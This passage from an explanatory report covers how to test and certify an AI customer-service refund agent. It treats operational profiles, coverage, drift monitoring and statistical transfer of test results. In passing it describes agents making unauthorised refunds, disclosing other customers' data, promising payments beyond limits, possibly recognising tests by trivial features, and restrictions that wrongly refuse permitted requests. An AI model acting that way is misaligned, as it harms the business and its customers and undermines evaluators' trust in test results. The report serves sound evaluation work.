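The saving grows with the number of attributes. The full envelope has 347 pairs of values, and each scenario covers 36 of them. The evaluator needs at least 16 scenarios, because the four languages and four request types alone form 16 pairs. A standard statistical design covers all 347 pairs with 32 scenarios.

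The original 5,000 scenarios were all in English, so they missed at least 72 of the 347 pairs. More English scenarios would not have covered those 72 pairs, but the 32 scenarios would leave no pair uncovered. Pairwise coverage is therefore a useful check on a large test set, because a buyer can ask which pairs are missing as well as how many scenarios there were.

Covering a pair once shows very little about how often the agent fails on it. If the evaluator spread its 5,000 tests over the 32 scenarios, it would write about 156 versions of each, and each pair of language and request type would get about 312 trials. If the trials were independent and none led to a disclosure, the 95% upper bound on the disclosure rate for that pair would be about 1%. The mix of scenarios would also differ from the mix in the retailer's workload, so the evaluator could not use the overall failure rate as a forecast.

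Pairwise coverage can miss a failure that requires three values together. The four scenarios above do not include a Polish customer who sends a photograph about a $201 order. If the agent misread the decimal comma on a photographed Polish receipt, and this mattered only near the limit, it could still pass all four scenarios. Covering every combination of three values in the full envelope would take at least 48 scenarios, which is still feasible. But a language model responds to everything in its input together, including wording not listed in the table, so an evaluator shouldn't assume that its failures depend on only two or three listed attributes.

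### What human terms can miss

Ryan and McDermid (2024), in *Will the real Operating Domain please stand up?*, warn against relying too heavily on such descriptions. People describe a domain by the features that matter to them, such as fog, road markings and pedestrians, but a machine-learning component receives arrays of numbers, and the description may not name the differences that affect its output. More tests based on the description would then, at best, "plug a few more holes", while giving the testers false confidence.

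A description of where a system may be used can leave out what makes a situation difficult for it. One image-recognition program identified street art on a building as a bus. In a far more serious case, in Tempe, Arizona, in 2018, an automated test vehicle killed a pedestrian who was pushing a bicycle. The system repeatedly changed its classification of her and lost the information about her path each time. A description of road traffic would ordinarily include the terms "pedestrian" and "bicycle", but they don't reveal that a person pushing a bicycle was difficult for the system.

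The refund agent's table has the same weakness because it treats English as a single value. Seshadri and colleagues found that one agent's success rate differed by 11 percentage points between speakers of two varieties of American English. An evaluator could test every pair in the table using only messages in Standard American English and miss that difference.

Ryan and McDermid propose starting from the human description, examining the model to find out where it works, and using the gaps between the two to choose safeguards and monitors. They would retrain the model only if a gap posed a severe risk and the system's designers had no more effective way to deal with it. They are unsure how feasible this is, because someone would have to translate the model's internal distinctions into terms a safety engineer can use, and retraining could change those distinctions. The proposal looks even harder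 to carry out for a certifier of a commercial language model, who often cannot see the model's internals.

Their objection is a reason to revise an envelope after testing rather than abandon it. A retailer needs to know which messages it may send to the agent, and cannot follow a limit expressed in a model's internal numbers. If the evaluator finds that the agent often fails when a message mentions two orders, it can add "orders per message" to the table. The ISO standard allows such extensions. An evaluator could also derive the region from records of actual use, which would reveal attributes that nobody had thought to list.

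### Conversations and general-purpose assistants

Some boundaries remain vague however carefully the retailer describes them. A message may be a refund request, a complaint, a legal claim or all three, and no instrument can classify it the way a gauge can show whether rainfall exceeds 2.5 mm per hour. Customers may also change the subject, beginning with a question about a missing parcel, mentioning a second order halfway through, and ending by asking the agent to settle an invoice for their own business.

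The retailer can make such a boundary more objective by writing a rule, collecting examples on both sides of it and asking two employees to sort a sample of conversations independently. Their rate of disagreement measures how vague the boundary still is. If they disagree on 15 of 100 conversations, the boundary is too vague to support a claim that 99% of conversations stay inside it.

General-purpose assistants pose a different problem because their makers sell them for almost any office task. The nearest equivalent in driving is a level 5 vehicle, which can drive anywhere and, according to ISO, has an unlimited ODD. Testers then have no boundary to guide their choice of scenarios. Khlaaf therefore wants a separate risk assessment for each intended use of a general model, even when the same hazard recurs, because the hazard's source and consequences may differ between uses.

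A company could follow this advice by approving ten uses of an assistant and commissioning an assessment of each. This would be expensive, and employees would probably soon find an eleventh use. But it would be clear that nobody had assessed that use, whereas a single certificate for "office work" would seem to cover it.

### Limiting actions when language has no limits

Despite these difficulties, the retailer may not need to describe precisely what language the agent can handle if it can precisely limit what the agent can do. Customers may write anything, but the agent has only two tools, and the refund tool rejects payments above $200. This fits the approach in *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective* (2024), where Bloomfield and Rushby consider it infeasible to understand AI components well enough to assure them directly. They would instead trust those components as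 little as possible and surround them with simpler systems, or guards, that engineers can assure by conventional means. This can justify strong confidence in the whole system even when there is little confidence in the AI part.

The reply works well for disclosures if the order-lookup tool returns only the current customer's records. The certifier can then check the tool's code and permissions, and the customer's language makes no difference.

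It works less well for unauthorised refunds. If the tool enforced its limit during the evaluator's tests, all 22 unauthorised refunds were for $200 or less. The limit reduces the cost of each mistake but not the number of mistakes, so the total loss can still be large. If the agent refunded $200 for each of the 5,000 monthly messages in other languages, the retailer would lose up to $1 million a month. A daily cap would reduce the loss, but a cap low enough to make much difference would sometimes block refunds that the retailer owes.

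To prevent the mistakes themselves, a guard would have to determine whether a refund is justified. It could check the order date and whether the retailer had already refunded the order, but it could not easily check whether a photograph shows a broken lamp or whether a customer's explanation fits the policy. A second AI model used for those checks would need testing too. Bloomfield and Rushby acknowledge the same problem in driving, where a guard often needs AI to perceive the road. A limit on tools also doesn't restrict what the agent writes. The agent might promise a customer $500, and the retailer would then have to honour the promise or break it.

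Bensalem and colleagues argue that no single safeguard is enough. In their design, one layer checks a plan against the user's intentions and the organisation's rules, another checks whether current conditions are inside the ODD, and a third controls the actions as they happen. Theirs is a position paper, and one of the open problems it lists is how to estimate each layer's reliability from runs that are not independent of one another.

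### Keeping a model to its declared tasks

If the retailer cannot block every forbidden request in the tools, it has to rely partly on the model to stay within its tasks. The usual method is an instruction such as "answer only questions about orders and refunds". In a post on the forum LessWrong, Delcourt, Baek and colleagues describe testing this and other methods on two small open models, Llama 3.2 1B and 3B. They tried to make the models answer only science and technology questions.

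Instructions were fragile and often made the models worse at permitted questions without reliably stopping them from answering forbidden ones. Further training worked better, but reduced accuracy on the forbidden subjects only modestly. Simple classifiers that read the model's internal signals worked best. At the most informative layers, they separated permitted from forbidden questions with over 90% accuracy and had little effect on permitted work. Delcourt and colleagues report that a larger 2024 study by Yunis and colleagues also found that such classifiers reject forbidden requests well, but tend to refuse some permitted ones.

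These results show which methods are worth testing, but they are poor evidence about a modern customer-service agent. The two models answered only 33% and 48% of the permitted questions correctly before anyone restricted them, and the researchers describe the experiment as small. School subjects are also easier to tell apart than a refund request and a supplier's invoice. More capable models may follow instructions much better, although Huang and colleagues found that an explicit instruction raised Gemini 2.5 Pro's refusals of confidential requests to only 24.2%.

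A classifier with 90% accuracy can also block more legitimate requests than forbidden ones. Suppose 1,000 of the retailer's 100,000 monthly requests fall outside the envelope, and the classifier is right 90% of the time on both kinds of request. It would stop 900 forbidden requests, let 100 through, and turn away 9,900 legitimate ones. The retailer could send everything the classifier flags to employees, who would then handle 10,800 conversations a month, or it could make the classifier less strict and let more forbidden requests through. The evaluator should therefore report both error rates at the setting the retailer uses, measured on ordinary requests, plainly forbidden ones, and forbidden ones disguised as refund disputes.

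## Measuring where a system is actually used

A written envelope records what the retailer permits, but not what customers send or how often. The percentages in the refund agent's table were only the retailer's expectations. If they are wrong, an evaluator who uses them to divide 5,000 scenarios will test some kinds of request too much and others too little. The retailer can measure the real percentages if it already has logs; otherwise, it has to start with a trial or a simulation.

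### Building an operational profile

Operational profiles come from software engineering. In *Operational profiles in software-reliability engineering*, Musa (1993) wanted developers to divide their work among a program's functions according to how much people would use each one. In slides about a service that forwards phone calls and faxes, Musa (1999) put the profile before test preparation. StickyMinds' *More reliable software faster and cheaper* adds criticality, giving each function attention in proportion to both how much people use it and how much harm its failure would do.

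Suppose the evaluator has a year of logs from an earlier version of the refund agent. They first define the kinds of request, which should differ in how often the agent is likely to fail or how serious a failure would be. Each request needs exactly one label, so the evaluator needs a rule for requests that fit two kinds, such as a Polish message with a receipt attached. Requests outside the envelope, such as a supplier's invoice, should also have a label. Otherwise, people will give them the nearest permitted label, and the profile won't show the unauthorised use.

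Next, the evaluator draws a random sample from the whole year, because the mix of requests changes with the calendar. The June edition of the Economic Index, Anthropic's series of reports on how people use its Claude models, found that personal use rose from about 35% of conversations on weekdays to just under 50% at weekends (Anthropic, 2026). On 14 April, the day before the American filing deadline, tax questions were eight times as common as on an average day in May. A retailer that sampled only October would miss requests about product returns after Christmas.

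If 150 requests in a sample of 1,000 have documents attached, the estimated share is 15%, with a 95% margin of error of about 2.2 percentage points. For a system that handles 100,000 requests a month, the true number could be anywhere from 12,800 to 17,200. A kind of request that never appears in the sample could still make up to 0.3% of the workload, or 300 requests a month.

Labelling mistakes add an error that a bigger sample doesn't reduce, and it is worst for rare kinds of request. For example, requests for another customer's data might make up 0.5% of the workload. A program that recognises 95% of them, but also wrongly applies the label to 2% of all other requests, will report a share of about 2.5%, about five times the true share. People should therefore check a sample of the program's labels for each kind, including requests it didn't give that label.

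Finally, the evaluator multiplies each kind of case's share by its severity and divides the 5,000 tests in proportion to the results. The table's severity column assumes that a mistake on a disputed refund is three times as serious as one on a routine query, and that a mistake on either of the last two kinds is four times as serious.

| Kind of request | Original tests | By share | By share and severity |
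|---|---|---|---|
| Routine queries | 4,000 | 3,000 | 1,500 |
| Disputed refunds | 800 | 1,000 | 1,500 |
| Messages with attached documents | 200 | 750 | 1,500 |
| Messages in other languages | 0 | 250 | 500 |

If an evaluator divides 5,000 tests according to each kind of request's share of use, a kind that makes up 0.1% of requests gets only five tests, which is too few to assess the risk of a rare disaster. The evaluator can run more tests on kinds of requests where failure would be severe, but then has to weight each kind's result by its measured share of use when calculating the overall result.

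### Classifying use without reading conversations

Two employees can label 1,000 requests in a few days, but they can't label millions, and customers may not want them to read so many. *Clio* (Tamkin, McCain et al., 2024) describes a system Anthropic built that uses a language model to do this work.

For each conversation, Clio records attributes such as the language, the number of turns and the task. It turns the description of the task into an *embedding*, a list of numbers that is similar for texts with similar meanings, and groups similar embeddings into clusters. A model reads examples from each cluster and writes a title and summary for it. Clio then arranges the clusters in a hierarchy, from broad headings to narrow tasks.

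Clio uses four measures to protect privacy. The model leaves private details out of both its summary of each conversation and its summary of each cluster. Clio discards clusters with too few accounts or conversations, and another model removes any cluster whose summary still contains private information. An audit of 5,000 conversations found no private information in the final clusters. However, Tamkin and colleagues acknowledge that formal privacy guarantees are hard to apply to free text, and *CLIOPATRA* (2026) examines how to extract private information from Clio's output, so a retailer should treat the summaries as confidential.

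The method is cheap and fairly accurate. Clio put 94% of 19,476 invented chats with known topics in the right category, compared with 5% for guessing. Running it on 100,000 conversations, the number of requests the refund agent gets in a month, cost $48.81.

The drawback for safety work is the minimum cluster size. *CLIOPATRA* gives 50 chats as an example. If 40 customers a month tried to obtain someone else's data, the report could omit their attempts. The evaluator should always search for dangerous requests separately.

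Clio also showed that people who write in different languages ask for different things. Conversations in Japanese and Chinese, for instance, were more likely to be about elder care. The retailer's customers may differ in a similar way, so English scenarios translated into Polish might not match what Polish-speaking customers send.

### Why a provider's data may not fit one buyer

Published data on business use come mainly from the providers. In the January edition of its Economic Index, Anthropic (2026) analysed requests that other companies' software sent directly to its models in November 2025, traffic it describes as "mostly" business use. Computer and mathematical work, largely programming, made up 46% of this traffic, and correcting errors in software alone accounted for one in ten requests. Office and administrative work made up 13%, three percentage points more than in August. The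 ten most common tasks made up 32% of the traffic, compared with 24% on Claude.ai, Anthropic's chat service.

This mix is an average over many companies and may not match any one of them. An evaluator who copied it would devote almost half the refund agent's tests to programming, which the retailer's customers never ask for. The figures also leave out business traffic that reaches the models through other companies' platforms, and a single firm with a busy automated process may contribute more records than hundreds of small firms.

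The mix of tasks also changes quickly. In the March edition, Anthropic (2026) reported that the ten most common tasks made up 19% of Claude.ai use, down from 24%, as programming moved to automated business traffic. Public collections of chats are no better as a substitute. Tamkin and colleagues found many requests for image-generation prompts in WildChat and many attempts to probe the models' limits in another collection.

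Such data can still suggest kinds of use that a buyer forgot, but the share of each kind has to come from the buyer's own records. Finance.ua's *Anthropic представила інструменти, які дозволяють компаніям бачити, що саме вони отримують* reports that business customers can have Claude sort a sample of their own transcripts into types of work and list where it failed. The article's examples of failures are missing connections and tool errors, which leave a trace in the transcript, whereas an unauthorised refund might look like a success.

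### Deriving a region from data

A profile counts requests under headings that somebody chose. If an important boundary depends on a combination of values that no heading describes, the evaluator can try to derive that boundary from the records. *Defining Operational Conditions for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems from Data* (Christensen, Köster and colleagues, 2026) describes a five-step method for doing this with numerical conditions. For the refund agent, these might be the order value, the days since purchase and the number of messages so far.

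1. Collect records from inside the region, and any known to lie outside it. Set some of the inside records aside, and merge duplicates among the rest.
2. Treat each remaining record as an anchor point with a *kernel*, a function that equals 1 at the anchor and falls towards 0 with distance. Kernels are wide where anchors lie close together and narrow around isolated ones.
3. Combine the kernels into one score for any point x, where αᵢ(x) is the value of anchor i's kernel there:

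   α(x) = 1 − (1 − α₁(x)) (1 − α₂(x)) … (1 − α_N(x))

If two anchors each give 0.6 and the others give 0, the score is 1 − 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.84.
4. Shrink the kernels that contribute most to any known outside point, until every such point scores below a chosen limit.
5. Use the records set aside in the first step to choose the score at which the region ends. The user decides what fraction of normal records the region may wrongly exclude, for example 10%.

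Christensen and colleagues tested the method on data for an aircraft collision-avoidance system whose true region they knew. At least 99% of the points in the derived region were also in the true region. But with the 10% setting, the derived region covered only 59% of the sampled points in the true region for vertical manoeuvres and 46% for horizontal ones, because the recorded flights never entered large parts of the true region.

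They also compared it with a simpler method, the *convex hull*, which draws the smallest shape without dents or holes around all the records. The hull wrongly accepted 55% of points from a zone they had deliberately excluded. The kernels accepted 4%, or about 0.6% when given examples from the zone. For instance, the refund agent's logs might contain cheap orders with long conversations and expensive orders with short ones. A convex hull would also include moderately expensive orders with fairly long conversations, even if none had occurred.

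Christensen and colleagues say that the region shows where data are dense and doesn't establish that operation there is safe. If the agent has paid fraudulent claims for a year, those claims lie well inside the region. The researchers haven't tested the method on data that shift between development and use. The method also performs worse as the number of conditions grows. In one test with five conditions and few records, the derived region and the true one shared at most 3% of their combined volume at the default kernel width and a fixed threshold, though another width raised this to as much as 59%. Text embeddings usually have hundreds of dimensions, so the method seems better suited to a few numerical conditions than to customers' text.

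For text, clustering is more practical. The evaluator embeds test scenarios and live messages with the same model, clusters them together, and counts how many of each fall in each cluster. The fraction of live messages in clusters with no tests estimates the *untested share*, the fraction of the workload that belongs to kinds of use no test covered.

This estimate depends on how the messages are clustered. Almost every cluster will contain a test if there are ten large ones, but many will not if there are a thousand small ones. Embeddings can also group together messages that are very different for the agent. For example, Polish and English complaints about a broken lamp may fall in the same cluster, which could then look well covered even if all its test scenarios are in English. The evaluator should try several numbers of clusters and compare languages and attachments separately.

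### Telling test items from live ones

An evaluator can also compare test scenarios with live messages without using headings or clusters. The evaluator mixes equal numbers of each, trains a classifier on part of the mixture to tell them apart, and measures its accuracy on the rest. If both came from the same distribution, no classifier could do better than 50% on average.

It is easy to misread the accuracy. Let P(k) be the share of kind k in the tests and Q(k) its share in use. The overall difference between the two profiles is

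D = ½ Σ |P(k) − Q(k)|

and the best possible classifier that sees only the kind of request has an accuracy of ½ + D/2. For the refund agent, the four differences are 20, 4, 11 and 5 percentage points, so D is 20% and the best accuracy is 60%. That sounds close to guessing. Yet the tests contained only about a quarter of the document messages they should have had, and no messages in other languages at all.

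If the evaluator fixed everything except the missing languages, the classifier could reach an accuracy of at most about 52.5%. With 1,000 items held back for checking, chance alone moves the result by about three points either way, so the evaluator could easily overlook the gap. A result near 50% can also mean that the classifier is weak.

High accuracy may have a trivial cause. If every invented order number starts with the same digit, the classifier could reach 99% without finding any difference that affects refunds. The evaluator should look at which features the classifier relies on and retrain it without the trivial ones. The trivial features still matter, because an agent might use them to recognise a test.

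AutoODD searches for where the agent fails, which none of these methods shows. A language-model agent writes test cases, records how the tested model handles them, and estimates where failures are likely, choosing further cases where the estimate is most uncertain. For the refund agent, such a search might find that it mishandles photographed receipts with a decimal comma. As with other adversarial tests, the failure rate among the chosen cases is not the failure rate in use, so the evaluator still has to find out how many live messages resemble those cases.

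### Buyers without logs

A retailer that has never used an AI agent may have records of customers writing to its staff. These records are a good start, though people may write differently to an AI agent, and some will try tricks on it that they wouldn't try on a person.

In a pilot, the retailer could give the agent to 2% of its customers for a month. The agent would receive about 2,000 requests, including roughly 300 with documents and 100 in other languages. The retailer should choose the customers at random, since volunteers may be more patient or more comfortable with computers. An employee can approve each payment while the retailer records what the agent would have paid without approval.

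In *shadow running*, the agent receives live messages but its output is not sent or acted on, and an employee answers the customer. This is safer, but because the customer responds to the employee, a shadow run can't show how the conversation would have continued after a mistake by the agent.

*Toward Pre-Deployment Assurance for Enterprise AI Agents* describes a shadow run at a Vietnamese bank, where an agent screened new customers for money laundering. It handled 27 cases correctly but missed two matches with a United Nations sanctions list. A simulated check then flagged the cause, a faulty rule that dropped accent marks from Vietnamese names. Even with no misses in 27 cases, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate would have been about 10.5%.

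The same paper tests whether a language model can write a useful simulated workload. The researchers compared four ways of instructing the model, one of which used an *ontology*, a structured description of an industry's roles, concepts and rules. With each method, they generated three sets of 30 scenarios for each of five combinations of industry and country, such as American healthcare and Vietnamese banking, making 1,800 scenarios in all. They used a second model call to judge how many of 125 legal requirements the scenarios tested. They also planted 25 faults in agents and checked how many the scenarios exposed.

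| What the model received | Legal requirements covered | Planted faults exposed |
|---|---|---|
| The agent's role and industry | 41% | 48% |
| Five invented personas and six types of scenario | 33% | 53% |
| Passages of text from the ontology | 45% | 57% |
| The full structured ontology, less 30% of the rules | 48% | 40% |

After correction for multiple comparisons, the ontology's advantage in coverage was statistically significant only against the personas. The methods did not differ significantly in exposing faults. The advantage over personas also appeared with two other models, so it probably isn't specific to one model. The practical lesson is more modest than the paper's title suggests, because giving the model the relevant rules as plain text worked about as well as giving it a carefully structured ontology, and every method missed more than half the requirements.

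It is unclear what validates the simulator. Claude Sonnet 4 was the only judge for all the scenarios, including those it had written. The same author designed the ontology and the checklist, so the paper calls its safeguard against circularity a "pseudo-control". He also founded the company that sells the platform. The paper proposes approving agents that pass 95% of scenarios, but nobody has compared that threshold with incidents in actual use, and no agent in the study reached it.

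Even a simulator that covered every requirement would not show how often each situation occurs. To validate a simulator, the retailer could use it before a pilot begins to predict the share of each kind of request and the agent's failure rate on each, then compare the predictions with the pilot results. If the simulator predicts that 5% of messages will include documents and 15% of pilot messages do, the retailer should replace the simulated shares with the measured ones and look for other errors in the simulator. A classifier trained to distinguish simulated messages from pilot messages would help find them.

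### Noticing departures in use

A profile describes the past, so the retailer also needs to notice when use moves away from it. Some departures break an explicit assumption that software can check. Sokolsky, Zhang and colleagues (2016), in *Monitoring Assumptions in Assume-Guarantee Contracts*, start from a contract of the form "if assumption A holds, then guarantee G holds". Developers can verify the guarantee before deployment, but only a monitor in the running system can check the assumption. The contract then becomes

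(A ⇒ G) and (not A ⇒ alarm)

To illustrate the difficulty, they use a program that calculates distance from GPS readings, each with a time, latitude and longitude on its own line. They consider two versions of the program, both correct for that format, and two changes to the input.

| | A new sensor adds altitude to each reading | The line breaks disappear |
|---|---|---|
| Program reads one number at a time | Mistakes altitude for time; the monitor probably raises an alarm | Works correctly |
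| Program reads one line at a time | Works correctly | Uses only the first reading; wrong distance, no alarm |

Whether a change is harmful therefore depends on the program as well as the input. The monitor misses the silent failure because every value it checks is still plausible. It would catch the failure under a stronger assumption, for instance that the data ends with a count of the readings.

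The refund agent could fail in the same way if an update to the order system switched dates from day-first to month-first. The agent might read an order of 3 April as one of 4 March and apply the return window wrongly. Checking that each date is valid would not catch this error, but comparing the order date with the payment date in another system would.

Other departures are gradual, and the retailer has to look for them statistically. Suppose it labels 1,000 random messages a week and raises an alarm when the share of any of the four kinds moves more than two standard errors from its expected value. About 5% of the checks will raise an alarm by chance, or roughly ten false alarms a year. A limit of three standard errors would reduce that to fewer than one a year. But if document messages then rose from 15% to 18% of the workload, the retailer would have a less than 50% chance of noticing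 in any given week.

These statistics are almost useless for rare requests. If attempts to trick the agent rose from 10 a month to 100, a weekly sample of 1,000 messages would contain about one of them. Scoring every message with a method like Christensen and colleagues' would avoid this problem and allow warnings that grow stronger as conditions become less familiar. But if the region is allowed to wrongly exclude up to 10% of normal records, as many as 10,000 of the retailer's 100,000 monthly requests could set off false alarms.

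### When inputs and failures move separately

Even when an alarm correctly detects a change in inputs, the change may have made failures less common. In the tests, the agent made an unauthorised refund on 0.1% of routine queries and 5% of messages with documents. A surge in delivery questions before Christmas would make routine queries a much larger share of the total and lower the overall failure rate.

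Failures can also rise while customers' messages stay the same. The vendor might replace the model, or the retailer might shorten its return window without updating the agent's instructions. Statistics calculated from the messages would not reveal either change. The retailer should log every change to the configuration and the refund policy, and monitor the agent's decisions as well as the messages it receives. If the agent's approval rate for disputed refunds jumps from 40% to 60% while the disputes stay the same, somebody should investigate.

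Field measurement gives the most direct evidence, but it is slow. Suppose reviewers check 50 disputed refunds a week and raise an alarm if they find six or more unauthorised payments in four weeks. If the failure rate stayed at the tested 1%, they would raise a false alarm in about one four-week period in 60. If the rate tripled to 3%, they would detect the increase within four weeks only about 55% of the time. Checking 200 disputed refunds a week, with a suitably adjusted limit, would make them much less likely to miss the increase, but reviewers would cost four times as much.

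## Estimating performance under conditions that were not tested

Field measurement starts only after launch, so a retailer still deciding whether to use the agent has to estimate the live failure rate from the tests. For the kinds of request the evaluator tested, this takes a little arithmetic and one important assumption. The tests give no estimate for messages in languages the evaluator did not test, so the retailer needs either more tests or some other reason to expect the agent to work on them.

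### The refund agent's failure rate in use

The agent made 22 unauthorised refunds in 5,000 scenarios, a rate of 0.44%. That rate is too low for this retailer because the agent rarely fails on routine queries, which made up 80% of the scenarios but a smaller share of the retailer's workload. To correct it, the evaluator multiplies the failure rate for each kind of query by that kind's share of the workload and adds up the results.

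| Kind of request | Failure rate in the tests | Share of the workload | Contribution to the overall rate | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Routine queries | 0.1% | 60% | 0.06 points | 0.03 points |
| Disputed refunds | 1% | 20% | 0.20 points | 0.07 points |
| Messages with attached documents | 5% | 15% | 0.75 points | 0.23 points |
| Messages in other languages | no tests | 5% | 0 to 5 points | no tests |
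| **Total** | | **100%** | **1.01 to 6.01 points** | **0.24 points (tested kinds)** |

The three tested kinds of message contribute 1.01 percentage points, or 1,010 unauthorised refunds a month, compared with the 440 estimated from the raw rate. The agent could handle every message in another language correctly or fail on all of them, so these messages could add 0 to 5 points. Based on the point estimates, the overall rate is therefore between 1.01% and 6.01%.

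A vendor might leave out the untested 5% and report 1.01 ÷ 0.95, or 1.06%. That assumes the agent fails as often in other languages as it does on the tested kinds taken together. The assumption may be right, but a buyer who sees only the 1.06% won't know that the figure depends on it.

The tested part also has sampling error. Its standard error is about 0.24 points, which gives a 95% interval of roughly 0.5 to 1.5 points. About 90% of the variance (the square of the standard error) comes from the 200 document scenarios, although they made up only 4% of the tests.

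Another way to express this loss of precision is the *effective sample size*. Each test result gets a weight w, its kind's share of the workload divided by its share of the tests. The weights are 0.75 for routine queries, 1.25 for disputed refunds and 3.75 for documents. Tibshirani, Barber and colleagues (2019), in *Conformal Prediction Under Covariate Shift*, give a common rule of thumb:

effective sample size = (Σ w)² / Σ w² = 4,750² / 6,312.5 ≈ 3,570

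The 5,000 tests therefore give about as much precision as 3,570 tests in the right proportions. Even this figure is too high, because the formula ignores where the failures occur. The kind of request with the largest weight also has the highest failure rate, and a simple random sample of about 1,600 live requests of the three tested kinds would have given the same standard error.

### Where further tests should go

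Suppose the evaluator can run 1,000 more tests. The first 200 should use messages in other languages, because the range for those messages is 5 points wide. If the agent failed on 10 of the 200, as it did with documents, these messages would contribute an estimated 0.25 points, with a standard error of about 0.08.

The other 800 tests should go to documents. If the system still failed on 5% of them, these tests would reduce the standard error for the tested kinds from 0.24 to about 0.13 percentage points. Another 800 routine queries would leave it at 0.24. With all 1,000 tests divided this way, the estimated failure rate would be 1.26%, with a standard error of about 0.15 percentage points, instead of a range from 1.01% to 6.01%.

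The evaluator should mostly write new scenarios rather than repeat old ones. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) explains why in *New Report*, a summary of its 2026 publication on the statistics of AI evaluation. The summary distinguishes *benchmark accuracy* (performance on a fixed set of questions) from *generalised accuracy* (performance on the larger population of similar questions). The margin of error is wider for generalised accuracy, because a different selection of questions would have given a different score. A difference between two models can therefore be statistically significant on a benchmark but not on the wider population.

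Repeating the 200 document scenarios would measure more precisely how the agent handles those 200, but the retailer's customers will send other documents. How much repetition helps depends on the task. In NIST's analysis of 22 language models, a set of models averaged about 83% on each of two groups of questions. Results on word problems about tables varied more from question to question, so new questions would add more information there. Results on logical fallacies varied more between attempts at the same question, so repeated attempts would be more useful.

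Generalised accuracy is still accuracy on questions like those in the benchmark. If the benchmark has no Polish questions, a better statistical model of the results won't show how the agent handles Polish.

### When a kind of request hides variation

The calculation assumes that, within each kind, the agent fails as often in use as it did in the tests. This can be wrong even if the agent's behavior doesn't change.

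Suppose 160 of the 200 document scenarios contained PDF receipts and 40 contained photographs, and the agent failed on 2 of the PDFs and 8 of the photographs. It then failed on 1.25% of the PDFs and 20% of the photographs, or 5% of the document scenarios overall. If half of the retailer's customers who attach something send photographs, the failure rate for documents in use is 10.6%. This raises the overall rate for the tested kinds from 1.01% to 1.85%, which means about 840 more unauthorised refunds a month.

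The evaluator could treat photographs as a separate category, but would have only 40 tests of them. With 8 failures in those 40 tests, the 95% confidence interval for the failure rate on photographs is about 9% to 36%. Using finer categories makes the assumption more believable, but the estimates are less precise because each category has fewer tests.

No set of categories can remove all the variation. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026), a language model produced 25 rewrites of harmful queries. The rewrites kept the original meaning, but the probability of a harmful answer sometimes changed by several orders of magnitude. The evaluator can't give each wording its own category, so the best remedy is to draw the scenarios in each category at random from real messages. Photographs, dialects and odd wordings then appear about as often as they do in use.

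A difference between the test software and the live system also breaks the assumption. Williams and colleagues separated this effect from the effect of a changed mix of conversations in their forecasts for GPT-5.4. They first replayed conversations from the model's own period of use and compared the results with the live rates, so any difference came from the replay software. They then compared those results with a replay of conversations from the previous model's period, so any difference came from the conversations. The two errors sometimes partly cancelled. Most of the largest errors came from the software, and reweighting would not have removed them because it corrects only for the mix.

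### Statistical tools and their conditions

*MMLA* (2026), a design for an AI system that learns from its own memory, allows three statistical links between tested and real conditions. The designers can argue that the distributions of tested and real conditions are equal, reweight the test results, or use a certified limit on how far the distributions differ. They must choose one before the qualification test. If none applies, the design defines no interval for performance in use, and the system fails to qualify. Arguing that the distributions are equal would require a random sample of the workload, which the refund agent's evaluator did not have.

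**Importance weighting.** The calculation for the refund agent is a simple form of importance weighting. In general, each request x has its own weight, w(x) = Q(x)/P(x), its probability in use divided by its probability in the tests. The weighted average of the test results then estimates the failure rate in use if three conditions hold:

- Every request that can occur in use could also have occurred in the tests.
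- The agent is as likely to fail on a given request in use as in the tests.
- The evaluator knows the weights or can estimate them well.

Messages in other languages violate the first condition, because their weight would be 5% divided by zero.

Researchers have begun to apply the method to language models. *Importance Sampling is All You Need* (2025) uses it to predict a model's score on a new set of programming tasks from its results on an old set. *Conditional Evaluation of Language Models with Cheap Auxiliary Signals* (Zhang, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) derives a version for tests that are expensive to check, in which a language model grades every test and people check a random subset. The method uses the language model's grades only to correct for chance differences between the subset and the full set, so grades that are consistently too high don't shift the result. The researchers tried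 the basic method on eight benchmarks, but the version that weights results to match a deployment is so far only theoretical.

To study rare failures, an evaluator can also oversample situations that make a failure more likely, then use weights to correct for the oversampling. Williams and colleagues suggest this for failures too rare to appear in their replays. *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs* (2026) tests a related method on models that write code. When the researchers used direct sampling with the same number of checks, they found no failures in most of the cases they studied.

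Statisticians call D, the overall difference between two profiles calculated earlier, the *total variation distance*. If each kind of request fails at the same rate in use as in the tests, the overall failure rate in use can exceed the overall rate in the tests by at most D. The refund agent's overall failure rate in the tests was 0.44% and D is 20%, so the bound on its rate in use is 0.44% plus 20 percentage points, or 20.44%.

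The bound is valid, even for the untested languages, but it is useless to the retailer. It allows for an agent that always fails on the under-represented kinds and never on the others, whereas the measured failure rate for documents was about 5%. The distance of 20 points also includes only differences between the four kinds, so the true distance is larger if the evaluator's documents differ from the customers' documents.

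*A theory of learning from different domains* (Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues, 2009) studies when a classifier trained on one kind of data will work on another. The refund agent acts as a classifier when it decides whether to pay. The paper's first theorem resembles the total-variation bound, but as printed it uses twice the distance, so it would add 40 points. It also adds a term for cases where the right answer has changed.

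Their second theorem replaces the distance with a less demanding one:

error in use ≤ error in tests + ½ d + λ + a margin for sampling

To find d, the evaluator searches a class of possible decision rules for the two whose rate of disagreement differs most between the tests and use. This requires only the messages, not the right answers. But λ is the combined error, in the tests and in use, of the best single rule in the class, so calculating it requires the right answers for live messages. An evaluator who had those could measure the agent's failure rate directly.

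The sampling margin is another problem. It grows with the *VC dimension*, which measures how varied the rules in the class are. Even with a VC dimension of only 10 and 5,000 messages from each side, the margin alone is about 78 percentage points at 95% confidence. The theorem helps explain why transfer fails when no single rule suits both settings, but it can't provide a figure for a certificate.

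**Weighted conformal prediction.** Conformal prediction gives a range for each new case instead of an overall failure rate. Suppose a program estimates how much each customer is owed, and the evaluator records the size of its error in each test. A margin slightly above the 90th percentile of those errors will cover the next case at least 90% of the time if the tests and live cases are exchangeable. Tibshirani and colleagues extended the method to live cases whose mix differs from the tests by weighting each error by Q(x)/P(x).

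The researchers tested weighted conformal prediction on 1,503 measurements of noise from aircraft wing sections, aiming for 90% coverage. When they changed the mix of measurements in the test data, ordinary conformal prediction covered only 82.2% of cases on average. With the correct weights, coverage rose to 90.8%, though it varied more from trial to trial because the effective sample was smaller. The researchers knew the correct weights because they had created the shift. The method requires the same three conditions as importance weighting, so it offers no guarantee for messages in other languages. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) shows that similar weights can handle label shift.

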